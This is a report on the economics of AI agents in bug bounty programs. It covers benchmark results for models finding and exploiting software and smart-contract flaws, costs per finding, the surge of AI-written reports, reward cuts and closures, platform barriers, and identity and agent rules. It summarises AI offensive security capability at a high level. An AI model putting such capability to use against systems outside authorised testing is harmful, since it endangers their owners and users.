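Other tests show the gap between finding and fixing persisted in later models. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when it was given an input that triggered them. Starting from nothing, it triggered a crash in 24.9% of tasks and produced a repair that passed the project's tests in 19.2%. It found and fixed the flaw that the test's designers had in mind in only 7.6%. A bounty program might pay for the other flaws too, so 7.6% is too low a guide to income. Each run had a budget of $10, so a crash cost at most about $40 on average.

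The pattern is similar for smart contracts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting flaws in them, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 just over six months earlier. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark's creators' conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck", and adds that agents' scores for detecting flaws are unstable from one test to another.

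Spending more on a model doesn't reliably improve results. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), most models detected between 31% and 38% of flaws in smart contracts, whether they cost $0.05 or $1.77 per case. On November 5, 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026) showed similar results for finding and patching bugs. Wonder led with 80.36% at $3.66 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash reached 75.36% at $0.05. Renting the cheapest model on the basis of these scores can be a mistake for longer searches with no known answer.

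### Flaws in Windows, at list prices

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested seven current models on twelve parts of the Windows kernel. The agents had the compiled code but no source code, no hints about where to look, and no internet access. For each flaw, they had to supply a program that crashed the system. A separate pipeline reran every crash on fresh machines, and a language model judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether two reports described the same flaw.

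The researchers valued each flaw at the maximum bounty for its type in Microsoft's program for test versions of Windows. Those maximums are $8,000 for a flaw that gives a user full control of the machine, $5,000 for one that lets an attacker run code over a network or through a disk image, $2,000 for an information leak and $500 for a plain crash. At these prices, the models found 248 flaws worth $661,000, for $26,023 in model fees.

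Nobody paid that $661,000. The table's last column applies the same prices only to flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

| Model | Flaws found | Model fees | Top price, all flaws | Top price, flaws still there nine months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $4,318 | $296,500 | $83,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $9,788 | $160,000 | $35,500 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $4,120 | $57,500 | $13,000 |
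| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $208 | $68,000 | $35,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $2,478 | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $5,020 | $38,000 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $92 | $11,000 | $500 |

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol are less than two points apart on Vals AI's leaderboard, but Sol found 29 times as many flaws in Windows. DeepSeek's model has the best ratio of price to fees, though its total comes from only 19 flaws, found in a single run per target. GLM 5.3 would have lost money, according to the last column.

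A hunter's actual income would fall between the two price columns. Microsoft had closed off 54 of the 64 most severe findings by September 2026, which suggests somebody else had found many of them, and a hunter who reported those might have been second. The surviving flaws are more likely to be new. Different models found some of the same ones, and counting each once leaves 70, worth about $131,000, or five times the fees for all seven models. More than one model found only 16 of the 70, so operators who use different models are not always competing for the same flaw.

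Even $131,000 is a generous estimate. The top price for full control of a machine requires a complete report, while these agents had to show only a crash. Turning a crash into a convincing demonstration can take a lot more work. The fees also leave out the cost of the virtual machines, which ran for about 2,000 hours, and of the model that judged the reports. Of 334 reports, 58 failed the check and 28 repeated a flaw already reported by the model that submitted them. An OpenAI grant supported the experiments, and an OpenAI model both ranked first and served as the judge, although people reviewed its verdicts and changed only ten.

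Whether bounties cover the cost also depends on when the operator stops the search. Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. Sol found 43 in its last third, nearly double the number in the third before. An operator can't tell beforehand whether a search will find more flaws or fewer as it goes on.

### Costs that developers have published

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) calls the company's model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Anthropic ran the model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, a free operating system, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine.

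Live in the Future, a website, reports that the one run that found the old flaw cost under $50. That figure understates the cost of the search, because nobody knew in advance which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. The site estimates the full cost at $300 to $1,000 per significant vulnerability. If the "several dozen" findings number 36 to 60, the whole campaign cost at most about $330 to $560 per finding, less than the average of $966 that HackerOne's clients pay per valid report. But a finding earns a bounty only if the software's owner offers one.

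The smart-contract study that Anthropic published in December 2025 is the closest any developer has come to the full calculation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues filtered 9.4 million contracts down to 2,849 that people were trading, that had public code and that had at least $1,000 in liquidity. None had a known flaw. The researchers then ran an agent based on GPT-5 once on each contract, entirely in a simulator.

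The 2,849 searches cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and exposed two flaws through which an attacker could have taken $3,694. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and could have yielded $1,847. That leaves a margin of $109 per flaw, or less than eight cents per search. An hour or two of a person's time per flaw would have used up that margin.

The value in this study is also the amount a thief could have taken, not what a bounty hunter could have earned. The researchers got no answer from one contract's developers and found no way to contact the other's, so an honest operator would have paid for the search and received no reward. Another researcher recovered the money from the first contract, and an attacker drained about $1,000 from the second four days after the agent found the flaw.

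The same researchers report much larger simulated thefts, totaling $550.1 million, on 405 contracts that criminals had already attacked. They say this can't show a profit, since they chose contracts known to be vulnerable. Their data on token use is more relevant to future costs. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a working attack fell by about 70%, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many working attacks. If most of the saving carries over to other software, the computing term in the formula will shrink quickly for every operator at once.

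### What live hunting has cost

Only two firms have publicly discussed the cost of running an agent on real bounty programs. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop in 2025 that bounties didn't cover that cost, but gave no figure.

FireCompass says its agent cost about $5,000 a month in cloud and AI computing from April to July 2026. It credits the low bill partly to its own small models, which handle routine decisions and leave the planning of attacks to more expensive models. At that rate, the agent cost about $15,000 from April to June, when it produced 150 reports, 19 of which were accepted. That is roughly $790 per accepted report. The estimated $18,000 in rewards exceeds the total cost by around $3,000.

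The $5,000 excludes the reviewers' pay. If one reviewer worked eight hours every weekday for those three months at an assumed $50 an hour, their wages would add $26,000 and turn the small surplus into a loss of about $23,000. If the agent had been the first to report all 77 of its genuine findings, it would have earned around $74,000 and made a profit of about $33,000.

FireCompass ran one review shift a day and compares this with running three. Three shifts at the same wage would cost $78,000, more than all 77 findings would earn at average rewards, even before computing costs. The firm's rewards may have been above average, and one reviewer could perhaps serve several agents. Still, faster review alone probably wouldn't have made this campaign profitable.

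| Evidence | Computing cost per finding | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, all agents, 2025 | About $90 | Checking, setting up each project, targets with no flaw |
| Windows test, all models, 2026 | $105 | Judging, virtual machines, full demonstrations |
| Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, 2026 | At most about $330–560 | Checking, and whether anyone pays |
| FireCompass, 2026 | About $790 per accepted report | Reviewers' wages |
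| Smart contracts, 2025 | $1,738 | Checking, reaching the owner |

These figures come from different models and kinds of software, so they can't be used to rank agents. All of them include the cost of failed runs, unlike the $50 figure for a single lucky run. The lowest costs come from tests where the researchers knew the targets had flaws. The highest come from competing for live bounties and from searching thousands of contracts, almost none of which had a flaw. An operator's costs are more likely to be near the high end.

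None of the five includes the wages of the people who built the agent. In BountyBench, adding a single system and its tasks took up to tens of hours of manual work. An operator can avoid much of the development cost by renting a ready-made agent, but competitors can rent one too.

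## What a flood of AI reports does to rewards

An operator can control much of what a search costs, but rewards depend partly on how many reports other people are filing. Report volume rose sharply in 2026. Lee dates the change on HackerOne to February, when new models and tools came out and volume more than doubled. Third-quarter volume was 130% higher than a year before and 22% higher than in the second quarter. October's volume was just below September's record.

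Bugcrowd reported in March that its queues had more than quadrupled in three weeks, an increase of more than 334%. This was a short spike, so the figure doesn't measure how much Bugcrowd's volume grew over the year.

The Russian platform Standoff has the clearest data on the quality of the new reports. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Standoff received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, 48% more than in the same months of 2025, and accepted reports of high or critical flaws rose 68%, from 792 to 1,334.

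These figures imply that Standoff received about 8,100 reports in 2025. If they arrived evenly through the year, the share it accepted fell from about 52% to 26%. In 2026 the platform received roughly 12,300 more reports than in the same months of 2025 and accepted 1,500 more, or about one for every eight additional reports. This estimate is rough because some of the 2026 reports may still have been waiting for a decision.

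Alexander Kolesov, who runs penetration testing at the Russian company Innostage, told Kommersant that advertising bug bounties as a way to make money had attracted people from other fields. He said they type requests like "hack the site" into an AI tool and submit whatever it returns to the platforms.

Bugcrowd traced its own spike to three groups. Newer hunters were running agents without checking the agents' findings, and a smaller number of automated pipelines were submitting many nearly identical reports. The third group apparently consisted of security firms training AI systems. They sent thin reports from several accounts and used Bugcrowd staff's verdicts to teach their systems which findings count as valid. Firms like these want the verdict more than the bounty, so a lower bounty would do little to deter them.

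### Why programs could not simply read faster

According to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* (2026), the problem is that a model can now write a convincing report for a few cents, but a person still takes as long as before to check whether it is true. Writing such a report used to require a real understanding of the flaw.

The flood of AI reports has made more work for the small team behind curl. According to Computer Weekly, more than 15% of the reports curl received in earlier years described confirmed vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and Stenberg, curl's founder, says each one takes longer to judge because the bad ones now look plausible.

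Large companies sometimes have the same trouble. Sophos describes a submission so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the flaw, which turned out to be made up.

### What programs changed between January and October

In Stenberg (2026), *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder announced that the project would stop paying rewards on January 31. He had already considered this in Stenberg (2025), *Death by a thousand slops*, where he accepted that ending rewards would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled professionals. He also doubted it would stop the flood completely, since many people who send in worthless reports seem to believe they are helping. He later told Computer Weekly that leaving HackerOne had an immense impact on the number of reports, but curl stopped paying at about the same time, so we can't tell which change did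 more.

In March, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a sponsored fund that rewards reports of flaws in open-source software. The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said that AI was speeding up discovery and that the balance between finding and fixing flaws needed to change. Unlike Stenberg's complaint, this one applies even if every report is correct. The fund's rewards had also fallen, but Blizine (2026) reports that a spokesperson attributed their level to an automatic adjustment that follows sponsors' contributions.

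The pause also stopped rewards at projects that relied on the fund. Node.js had offered bounties through it since 2016, and its volunteers have no budget of their own. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project still accepts and checks reports but can't pay for them.

Google changed its rewards for Chrome at the end of April. The base reward for a memory-safety flaw, a common error in how a program handles memory, is now $500, and it rises if an attacker can easily reach or exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek reports that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000, with another $250,000 for defeating a particular defense, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google explained that its own software can now describe a bug and suggest a fix, so it wants short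 reports with little more than a way to reproduce the problem. Long written explanations, which language models produce very easily, have lost most of their value to Google.

Two smaller companies stopped paying that spring. Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, paused its program in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Turso ended its program in May, IT Brew reported.

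In July, GitHub (2026) went further than asking for better evidence and announced a permanent, invitation-only program for researchers who consistently do good work. They get higher payouts, faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's engineers. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level from July 27. A critical flaw that used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more now earns public researchers a fixed $10,000 and invited researchers $30,000 or more. Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) reports that invited researchers earn about three to four times as much per report.

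A cut of this size can determine whether an agent makes money. In the earlier search-cost example, an operator who was first 68% of the time made $18 per search at a $1,000 reward but would lose $16 per search at $500.

Kommersant reports that Intel ended all cash rewards on Intigriti in September, but gives no source or reason. Intel was still promising them on its program page in April. The report is plausible but needs confirmation from Intel.

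On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google explained that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but hasn't said that the program will reopen then. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software), and some flaws may qualify under its cloud program.

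Google's pause removes little money from the market. Its open-source rewards were roughly $330,000 in 2025, or 2% of its total rewards. It had paid for about a third of the open-source reports it received that year, so report quality seems to have fallen steeply.

### Would lower prices thin the flood?

Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information. He thinks programs should respond to a larger supply of reports by paying less. He told Computer Weekly that bounties used to compensate hunters for time and expertise, but AI has made scanning quick and easy. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounty program, doubts that the size of the bounty has much effect on spam, because "any payment can be enough incentive for low-cost AI labour."

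Moussouris has the better argument about across-the-board reward cuts. Someone who spends a few cents on each report will keep filing when the reward falls from $1,000 to $100, but a hunter who spends a week on a flaw will go elsewhere. The cut could therefore leave a program with a worse mix of reports. GitHub's design partly avoids this by protecting the rewards of people who have already proved themselves. Careful newcomers, including operators of new agents, still have to work at the lower public rates until GitHub invites them.

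### Three separate reasons an operator earns less

Invalid reports lower income indirectly by slowing the review of good reports and taking up staff time, which makes a program less worth running. Eventually the company cuts its rewards or closes the program, as curl, Nextcloud, Turso and Google's open-source program did. An honest operator then loses income even if every report its agent files is correct. Filters can help, and Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad on HackerOne is improving, though he gives no figure.

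Duplicate reports of real flaws reduce each researcher's chance of being first. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). He meant a mailing list that pays nothing, but Lee sees the same pattern in paid programs that cover open-source code, where several researchers run similar scanners over the same files.

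Duplicates also rose faster than valid work when the pandemic brought many new hunters to one platform, so the effect doesn't depend on AI, though AI has made it faster. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that skilled hunters now find one way around a permission check and use AI to look for the same mistake across all of a client's systems. Flaws that used to surface over years can now surface within hours or days. The hunter who does this first may collect many rewards, while everyone else's agents find the same flaws too late. Filtering out spam can't restore the other hunters' income, because their late reports are accurate.

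**Companies that search their own software first** leave fewer flaws for outsiders to report. Sophos notes that a company with secret code has an advantage over outside hunters, because its AI tools can read the code while the hunters' tools can only probe the finished product. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 79 flaws in March 2026, 167 in April, 400 in August and 966 in September, according to TechRadar, which links the rise to Microsoft's use of Anthropic's Mythos model. We don't know how many of those flaws Microsoft found itself, and outsiders with AI tools were surely reporting more too.

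Microsoft still paid a record sum in the year to June 2026, but the steepest rise in fixes came after that year ended. Its next annual total will be better evidence of whether in-house searching replaces bounties.

Repairs may limit how fast companies can use up the supply of flaws. Researchers at 1Password's Off-by-1 Labs tested fixes written by AI in August and found that 49.3% left open at least one way to exploit the flaw, TechRadar reports. But a hunter earns nothing for reporting an unfixed flaw that the company already knows about, because the report is a duplicate.

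The three causes call for different responses from an operator. Careful checking protects the agent's reputation when spam is the problem, but it also slows submission, which makes duplicates more likely. If companies are clearing the bugs out of their own code, the operator has to look for targets that their tools don't cover.

### Total payouts kept rising

Payouts through HackerOne kept growing, by 26% in the first half of 2026 and faster in the third quarter, Sprague told Zorz. Security Affairs reports that Google also expects its total rewards to rise in 2026, despite the Chrome cuts.

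Payouts probably grew much more slowly than report volume. In the third quarter, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier. If payouts had grown by 50% that quarter, nearly twice their first-half growth rate, the average payment per report filed would still have fallen by about a third. Running an agent that files large numbers of unchecked reports is therefore a worse business than it was in 2025.

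The evidence is more encouraging for operators who submit good reports. HackerOne's average payment per valid report hardly changed in the year to June 2026, but the GitHub cut took effect after June, so the average may be lower in the second half of the year. Demand may be growing for reports on AI systems. Sprague says the number of programs that cover them doubled in two years, and valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%.

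HackerOne has coped with the volume better than the small projects did. In October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before, and it confirmed or rejected 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience looked quite different from most programs', because open-source projects have small teams and little protection from incoming reports. Prins has a commercial interest in this view, but the closures support it. Apart from Intel, the programs that stopped paying were open-source projects or companies with open-source products. Google, which could have afforded more reviewers, closed only the part of its program that covers public code.

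### Deposits, caps and track records

Platforms have also added rules that make it harder to file reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects many of these rules and covers their economics. Immunefi, Code4rena and Sherlock specialize in blockchain software.

| Platform | Rule | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report every 24 hours until the first paid report | New researchers |
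| Cantina | A deposit with each bounty submission, which Cantina keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI work and refunds if an honest report fails | Everyone |
| Code4rena | A cap on submissions that depends on the researcher's record | Mostly researchers with weak records |
| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | Researchers with short or weak records |
| Bugcrowd | A limit on how many reports may await a decision at once | Accounts with poor results |

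Sherlock's rule dates from July 2023, before the surge. Bugcrowd also bans accounts for mass submission. It reviews any account that files ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if unchecked AI output is to blame. When a program launches, researchers may not use automation to claim common types of flaw without showing any harm. They must submit through a browser and pass a check that a person is present, which Bugcrowd says ensures accountability. Identity checks for paid programs serve the same purpose.

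Node.js adopted its own record requirement after it received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. That is only about one a day, but Node.js says it was more than its team of volunteers could handle.

These rules reduce the advantage of an agent that can search many targets at once. XBOW filed nearly ten reports a day in its busiest quarter. A new account on Immunefi can file one a day until it has earned something, and a limit on open reports ties an operator's output to how fast the platform reviews them. An operator can build a record once and use it for many later reports, but a requirement for a deposit or a working proof applies to every report. An operator who checks carefully should get most deposits back, so the main cost of deposits is having money tied up while reports await review.

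### Do the barriers help the companies?

Oyama and colleagues ask whether rules like these benefit the companies that run bounty programs. They extend a game-theory model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which skilled hunters and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. The company announces a bounty, then hunters decide whether to take part and everyone chooses how hard to search. Only the first to find a flaw gains anything from it.

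The barrier is a single cost, which covers deposits, proofs, paperwork and caps. Hunters join as long as their expected payoff from searching is at least as large as this cost, so the number of hunters settles where

expected payoff per hunter = cost of the barrier

A higher barrier therefore leaves fewer hunters. Criminals never use the platform and pay nothing. The company's costs, apart from fixed ones, are:

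cost = K × (m × B × D + n × H × p) + β × n × a

K is the chance that a severe flaw is still in the software at release. Each of the m criminals has a chance B of finding the flaw first, in which case the company suffers damage D. Each of the n hunters has a chance H of finding it first and earning the bounty p. In the last term, a is each hunter's effort, so n × a is the total search effort, and β is the burden of checking the reports that one unit of effort produces.

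In the main numerical example, the barrier rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's units, and the number of hunters falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining hunter works about 17% harder, but total effort falls by about 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68. Criminals win more races, and the company is 1.18 units worse off, counting its savings on bounties but not checking costs. The higher barrier saves about 5.57 units of checking costs for each unit of β, so it leaves the company better off when β is above 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.21.

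| Checking burden (β) | Change in the company's cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | −3.28 |

A barrier helps a company only when its checking burden is above a threshold, which is higher for companies that would suffer more from a break-in. The threshold is about 0.12 if the damage per flaw is 10 units instead of 30, and 0.85 if it is 100. Barriers are more likely to help a small open-source project swamped with reports than a bank whose platform already handles most of the checking.

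In the model, hunters who stay win more often, because each one's chance of being first to a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. But hunters stop leaving once the payoff matches the cost of getting past the new barrier, so the extra winnings only offset that cost. An operator who could meet the requirements for less than other hunters would keep some of the gain. Agent operators might manage this when the requirement is a working proof, which agents can write and test themselves. This goes beyond Oyama and colleagues' results, because their model treats all skilled hunters as identical.

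Several of the model's assumptions matter a great deal:

- **The bounty stays fixed when the barrier rises.** A company that resets its bounty each time almost never gains from a barrier, because it can get fewer hunters just by paying less. GitHub's public cut resembles this alternative.
- **Checking work rises in proportion to total effort, and every report costs the same to check.** In practice, staff can dismiss obvious nonsense faster than they can confirm a subtle flaw.
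- **The reports include no spam.** The rules exist mainly to keep out worthless reports, so the model leaves out their chief benefit. It also leaves out the surge in volume from AI.
- **Hunters and criminals look for the same flaws.** Research by RAND found that the two groups seldom find the same ones within a short period. If they mostly search in different places, losing hunters does less damage.
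- **The numbers are illustrative.** Oyama and colleagues chose them to match the earlier model's examples. When they reduce the criminals' gains to more realistic levels, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so barriers help more companies.

The model's omission of spam is the most serious of these for judging the events of 2026. It makes the model better evidence that barriers have a hidden downside than that the platforms were wrong to adopt them. Oyama and colleagues accept that a filter that removed only worthless reports would be better than any barrier, but such filters are hard to build. They cite GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys. Reviewers closed its reports of exposed private keys as "informative" because it hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited, which would have required an actual attack.

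Oyama and colleagues also offer companies a test that doesn't depend on the paper's own numbers. A stricter rule has certainly helped if the savings on checking and bounties exceed the damage from one break-in multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a company saves $200,000 and receives three fewer severe reports. If a break-in would cost $50,000, the rule has saved money even if criminals exploit all three unreported flaws. If a break-in would cost $100,000, the company can't be sure, because criminals may not exploit all three.

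## The identity a bounty hunter must prove

Deposits and caps limit how many reports an operator can file, while identity rules determine who may report to a paid program and who can receive the money.

HackerOne already verified researchers' identities before paying them, and in 2026 it began verifying anyone who submits a report to a paid program. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, financial regulations require HackerOne to know whom it is paying, while it added the submission check to reduce low-quality reports, triage valid ones faster and tie each researcher's reputation to a verified identity. HackerOne could therefore drop the submission check if low-quality reports subsided, but it would still have to identify the people it pays.

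### What HackerOne asks a researcher for

HackerOne's *ID Verification* requires a researcher to be at least 18 and hold a physical identity document, such as a passport, national identity card, residence permit or driver's license. Veriff carries out the check online. The researcher photographs the original document and may also have to take a live selfie. HackerOne makes the final decision, usually within 72 hours. The client whose software the researcher wants to test can't influence the decision or waive the requirement.

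HackerOne admits members under 18 with a parent's or guardian's agreement, but they can't use the ordinary identity check and have to ask support staff for another way to prove who they are.

Each person can verify only one profile and must do it personally. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who submits a false document or lets somebody else complete the check. A verification lasts 12 months, and a researcher who doesn't renew it loses the right to submit to paid programs. HackerOne can also ask for a new check at any time.

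HackerOne Clear, a separate tier with its own programs, requires a criminal background check, a strong record of reports and at least $15,000 in lifetime bounties. A capable agent can help its operator reach the $15,000, but the operator has to pass the background check.

Someone who can't or won't prove their identity can still help get flaws fixed through vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), but can't earn a bounty.

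### Tax forms, sanctions and forfeited rewards

A researcher also needs an approved tax form before HackerOne will pay, and must renew it every three years. Under HackerOne's *Tax Forms*, the name on the form must match the name on the identity check. Nobody can change the form's holder afterward, and members may not send their rewards to a third party, so the reward goes to whoever passed the identity check.

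HackerOne lets members use a pseudonym in public, so rival hunters need not learn who they are. Each member appoints HackerOne to accept rewards on their behalf, so a client settles its debt to the researcher by paying HackerOne.

Members must also comply with export controls and with the economic sanctions of the US, the UK, the EU and any other relevant country. If HackerOne has reason to believe a member is breaking the law, it can end their access immediately and withhold their rewards until they supply information that supports a lawful claim to the money. A member who never does so may forfeit it.

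A company can add its own conditions. GitHub can't reward anyone who is on a US sanctions list or lives in a country or region under US sanctions. It also excludes its own employees and contractors until six months after they leave, along with anyone who worked on a report with them. Researchers who can't accept a reward should tell GitHub when they submit the report, because GitHub can't reverse a payment.

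GitHub also recommends that researchers add their HackerOne email address to the GitHub accounts they test with, which helps its staff tell them apart from attackers. An agent's traffic can look very much like an attack, so its operator has particular reason to follow this advice.

### How Bugcrowd's rule differs

Bugcrowd acted first, requiring identity checks from March 2026 for accounts that had filed ten or more invalid reports. Two months later it extended the requirement to every researcher who wants to submit to a managed bounty program, meaning one that Bugcrowd runs for a client. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* exempts "on-demand" programs and researchers who have already passed an identity or background check.

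| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rule for all researchers | July–September 2026 | May 2026 |
| What the researcher shows | A physical identity document, and a live selfie if asked | An identity document and a photo of their face |
| Company that runs the check | Veriff | Jumio |
| How long it lasts | 12 months | Designed as a one-time check |
| Unpaid programs | No identity check | No identity check, but a test that a person is present |
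| Reports made with AI | Researcher must validate them, and a human expert must confirm an agent's findings | Researcher must review and validate them by hand |

Bugcrowd is more explicit about the behavior it wants to stop. It found that many worthless reports came from new accounts or from people who switched between accounts. Some used several at once to spread out their reports or to keep submitting after a penalty. When it announced the rule, Bugcrowd said every submission must be "attributable to a responsible individual". It acknowledged that the rule was a change from how bounty platforms had historically worked.

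An identity check ties penalties to a person, so it should mainly deter people who expected to abandon an account once it had a bad record. It doesn't make reports more accurate. A sincere beginner who believes everything a chatbot writes will pass the check and still file a bad report.

The evidence so far is consistent with this limited role for identity checks. Lee says several measures, including automatic closures and new controls for clients, have together improved HackerOne's ratio of good reports to bad. Nobody outside HackerOne can tell how much of the improvement came from identity checks.

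### HackerOne's rules for agents

HackerOne's principles for hackbots have barely changed since Prins announced them in February 2025. The ban on full autonomy no longer includes the word "yet", but a human must still confirm each finding, and the operator is still responsible for the agent and receives the reward.

HackerOne has since become stricter about misuse. Members who submit large numbers of poor or unverified reports, including with AI tools, receive a final warning for the first offense, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third. Unprofessional behavior leads to a permanent ban only at the sixth offense. HackerOne can also limit an account's reports, ask for further verification or remove its eligibility for private programs.

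The requirement for human confirmation covers both paid and unpaid programs. But HackerOne's code doesn't define an expert or set a minimum amount of checking, so the rule depends largely on holding operators responsible for bad reports. That gives a careful operator a good reason to hire a competent reviewer, but it is less clear how closely people will supervise an agent whose reports are usually right.

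An operator needs permission from the program as well as the platform, because individual programs can still refuse automated testing. In mid-2025, Prins advised clients with such bans to consider rewriting them to focus on the quality of a finding rather than how someone found it.

### Companies that run agents

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) added separate rules for companies, including most of the firms with well-known agents, and for people who work on a company's behalf. The rules don't cover individuals who collaborate with each other or individuals who form a company only to receive their own rewards. Two friends who build an agent and split the bounties, as Thacker and JD did, would therefore normally count as individuals.

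Whether a hunter counts as an individual or a business can depend on how they pay for an agent. Under HackerOne's terms, a member whose contract requires sharing rewards with a third party is acting commercially. A hunter who rents an agent for a flat monthly fee would probably remain an individual, but one who owes the agent's maker a share of each bounty would probably need a business account.

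A company must give HackerOne its legal name, where it is registered and a list of the people who can use its account. It also needs at least one account owner, a legally authorized representative who must pass an identity check every 12 months. The company is responsible for everything done through the account. If no registered owner remains, HackerOne can pause the account, so an agent should not be able to keep earning through it after the owners have left.

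HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* provides no separate way for AI agents to register, and says that a group working under a shared identity and legal entity belongs in a business account. Each business has one profile, one reputation and one place on the leaderboard. If a firm runs a hundred copies of its agent, they all share that record, and careless work by a few can damage the standing of the rest.

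HackerOne's terms also limit what a company can gain from bounty hunting beyond the rewards. Companies may not use data or reports obtained through the platform to train or improve AI models unless HackerOne or the program's policy expressly permits it. They need written permission to use HackerOne's name in press releases or marketing outside its published guidelines. They also need a client's approval to publicize that they took part in that client's program. Firms such as XBOW have treated their HackerOne record as proof that their product works, so limits on advertising it make unprofitable hunting harder to justify.

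### Approval to use the model

An operator may also need approval from the company that makes the agent's model. AI developers now restrict advanced hacking abilities to approved users, because thieves as well as bounty hunters can use them to find and exploit flaws. A verified HackerOne account isn't enough for this approval, because HackerOne checks who is behind a report and whom to pay, while the developer has to decide whether to trust a customer with a potentially dangerous tool.

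Access can make a large difference to income because models differ so much, as the Windows test showed. If a developer reserves its strongest model for approved operators, those operators will have fewer rivals for the flaws that only that model can find. Other operators will compete with everyone who uses generally available models, which makes duplicate reports more likely.

An operator with approval to use a model can't necessarily use it on every program. HackerOne's terms bar companies from putting confidential information from the platform into third-party AI tools unless HackerOne or the client expressly permits it. A model rented from another company probably counts as such a tool, so the restriction matters less to firms that run their own models. It would clearly cover the rules of a private program or a password that a client supplied for testing. It is less clear whether it covers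 a flaw the agent found itself, since that information didn't come from the platform.

Developers can restrict a model this way only while they control access to it, and they don't control access to open-weight models, which can already find flaws without human help. Governments have so far paid more attention to models that companies keep on their own servers. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing AI models but didn't publish it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research policy, cites reports that the framework offers the government a voluntary 30-day period to test leading closed models for cyber abilities and excludes open-weight ones.

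The restrictions therefore affect how good an agent operators can rent more than whether operators can hunt at all. Platforms' identity and payment rules apply no matter which model found the flaw.

### Who receives the money

When a person uses AI to help find a vulnerability, that person passes the identity check, signs the tax form and receives the reward. HackerOne does not reduce the reward because AI helped.

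When an agent does most of the searching, its operator receives the reward. If the operator is an individual, the arrangement is the same as for a person using AI. If it is a company, the company joins the platform and receives the payment, and a verified person represents it there. The employees who built the agent and checked its findings receive whatever their employer pays them.

A US appeals court took a similar view of who is acting when a person directs an agent. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned an order Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser lets an AI agent use websites on a customer's behalf. According to *Policy Pulse*, the court treated the agent as "a tool, not a person" and found that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's site. The ruling covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the equivalent California law, and leaves Amazon's other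 claims open.

The decision has a downside for operators, who can't blame an agent for testing a system outside a program's scope if the agent is only a tool. The court was considering agents that follow a user's instructions, so its reasoning doesn't establish who would be responsible for an agent that nobody directs.

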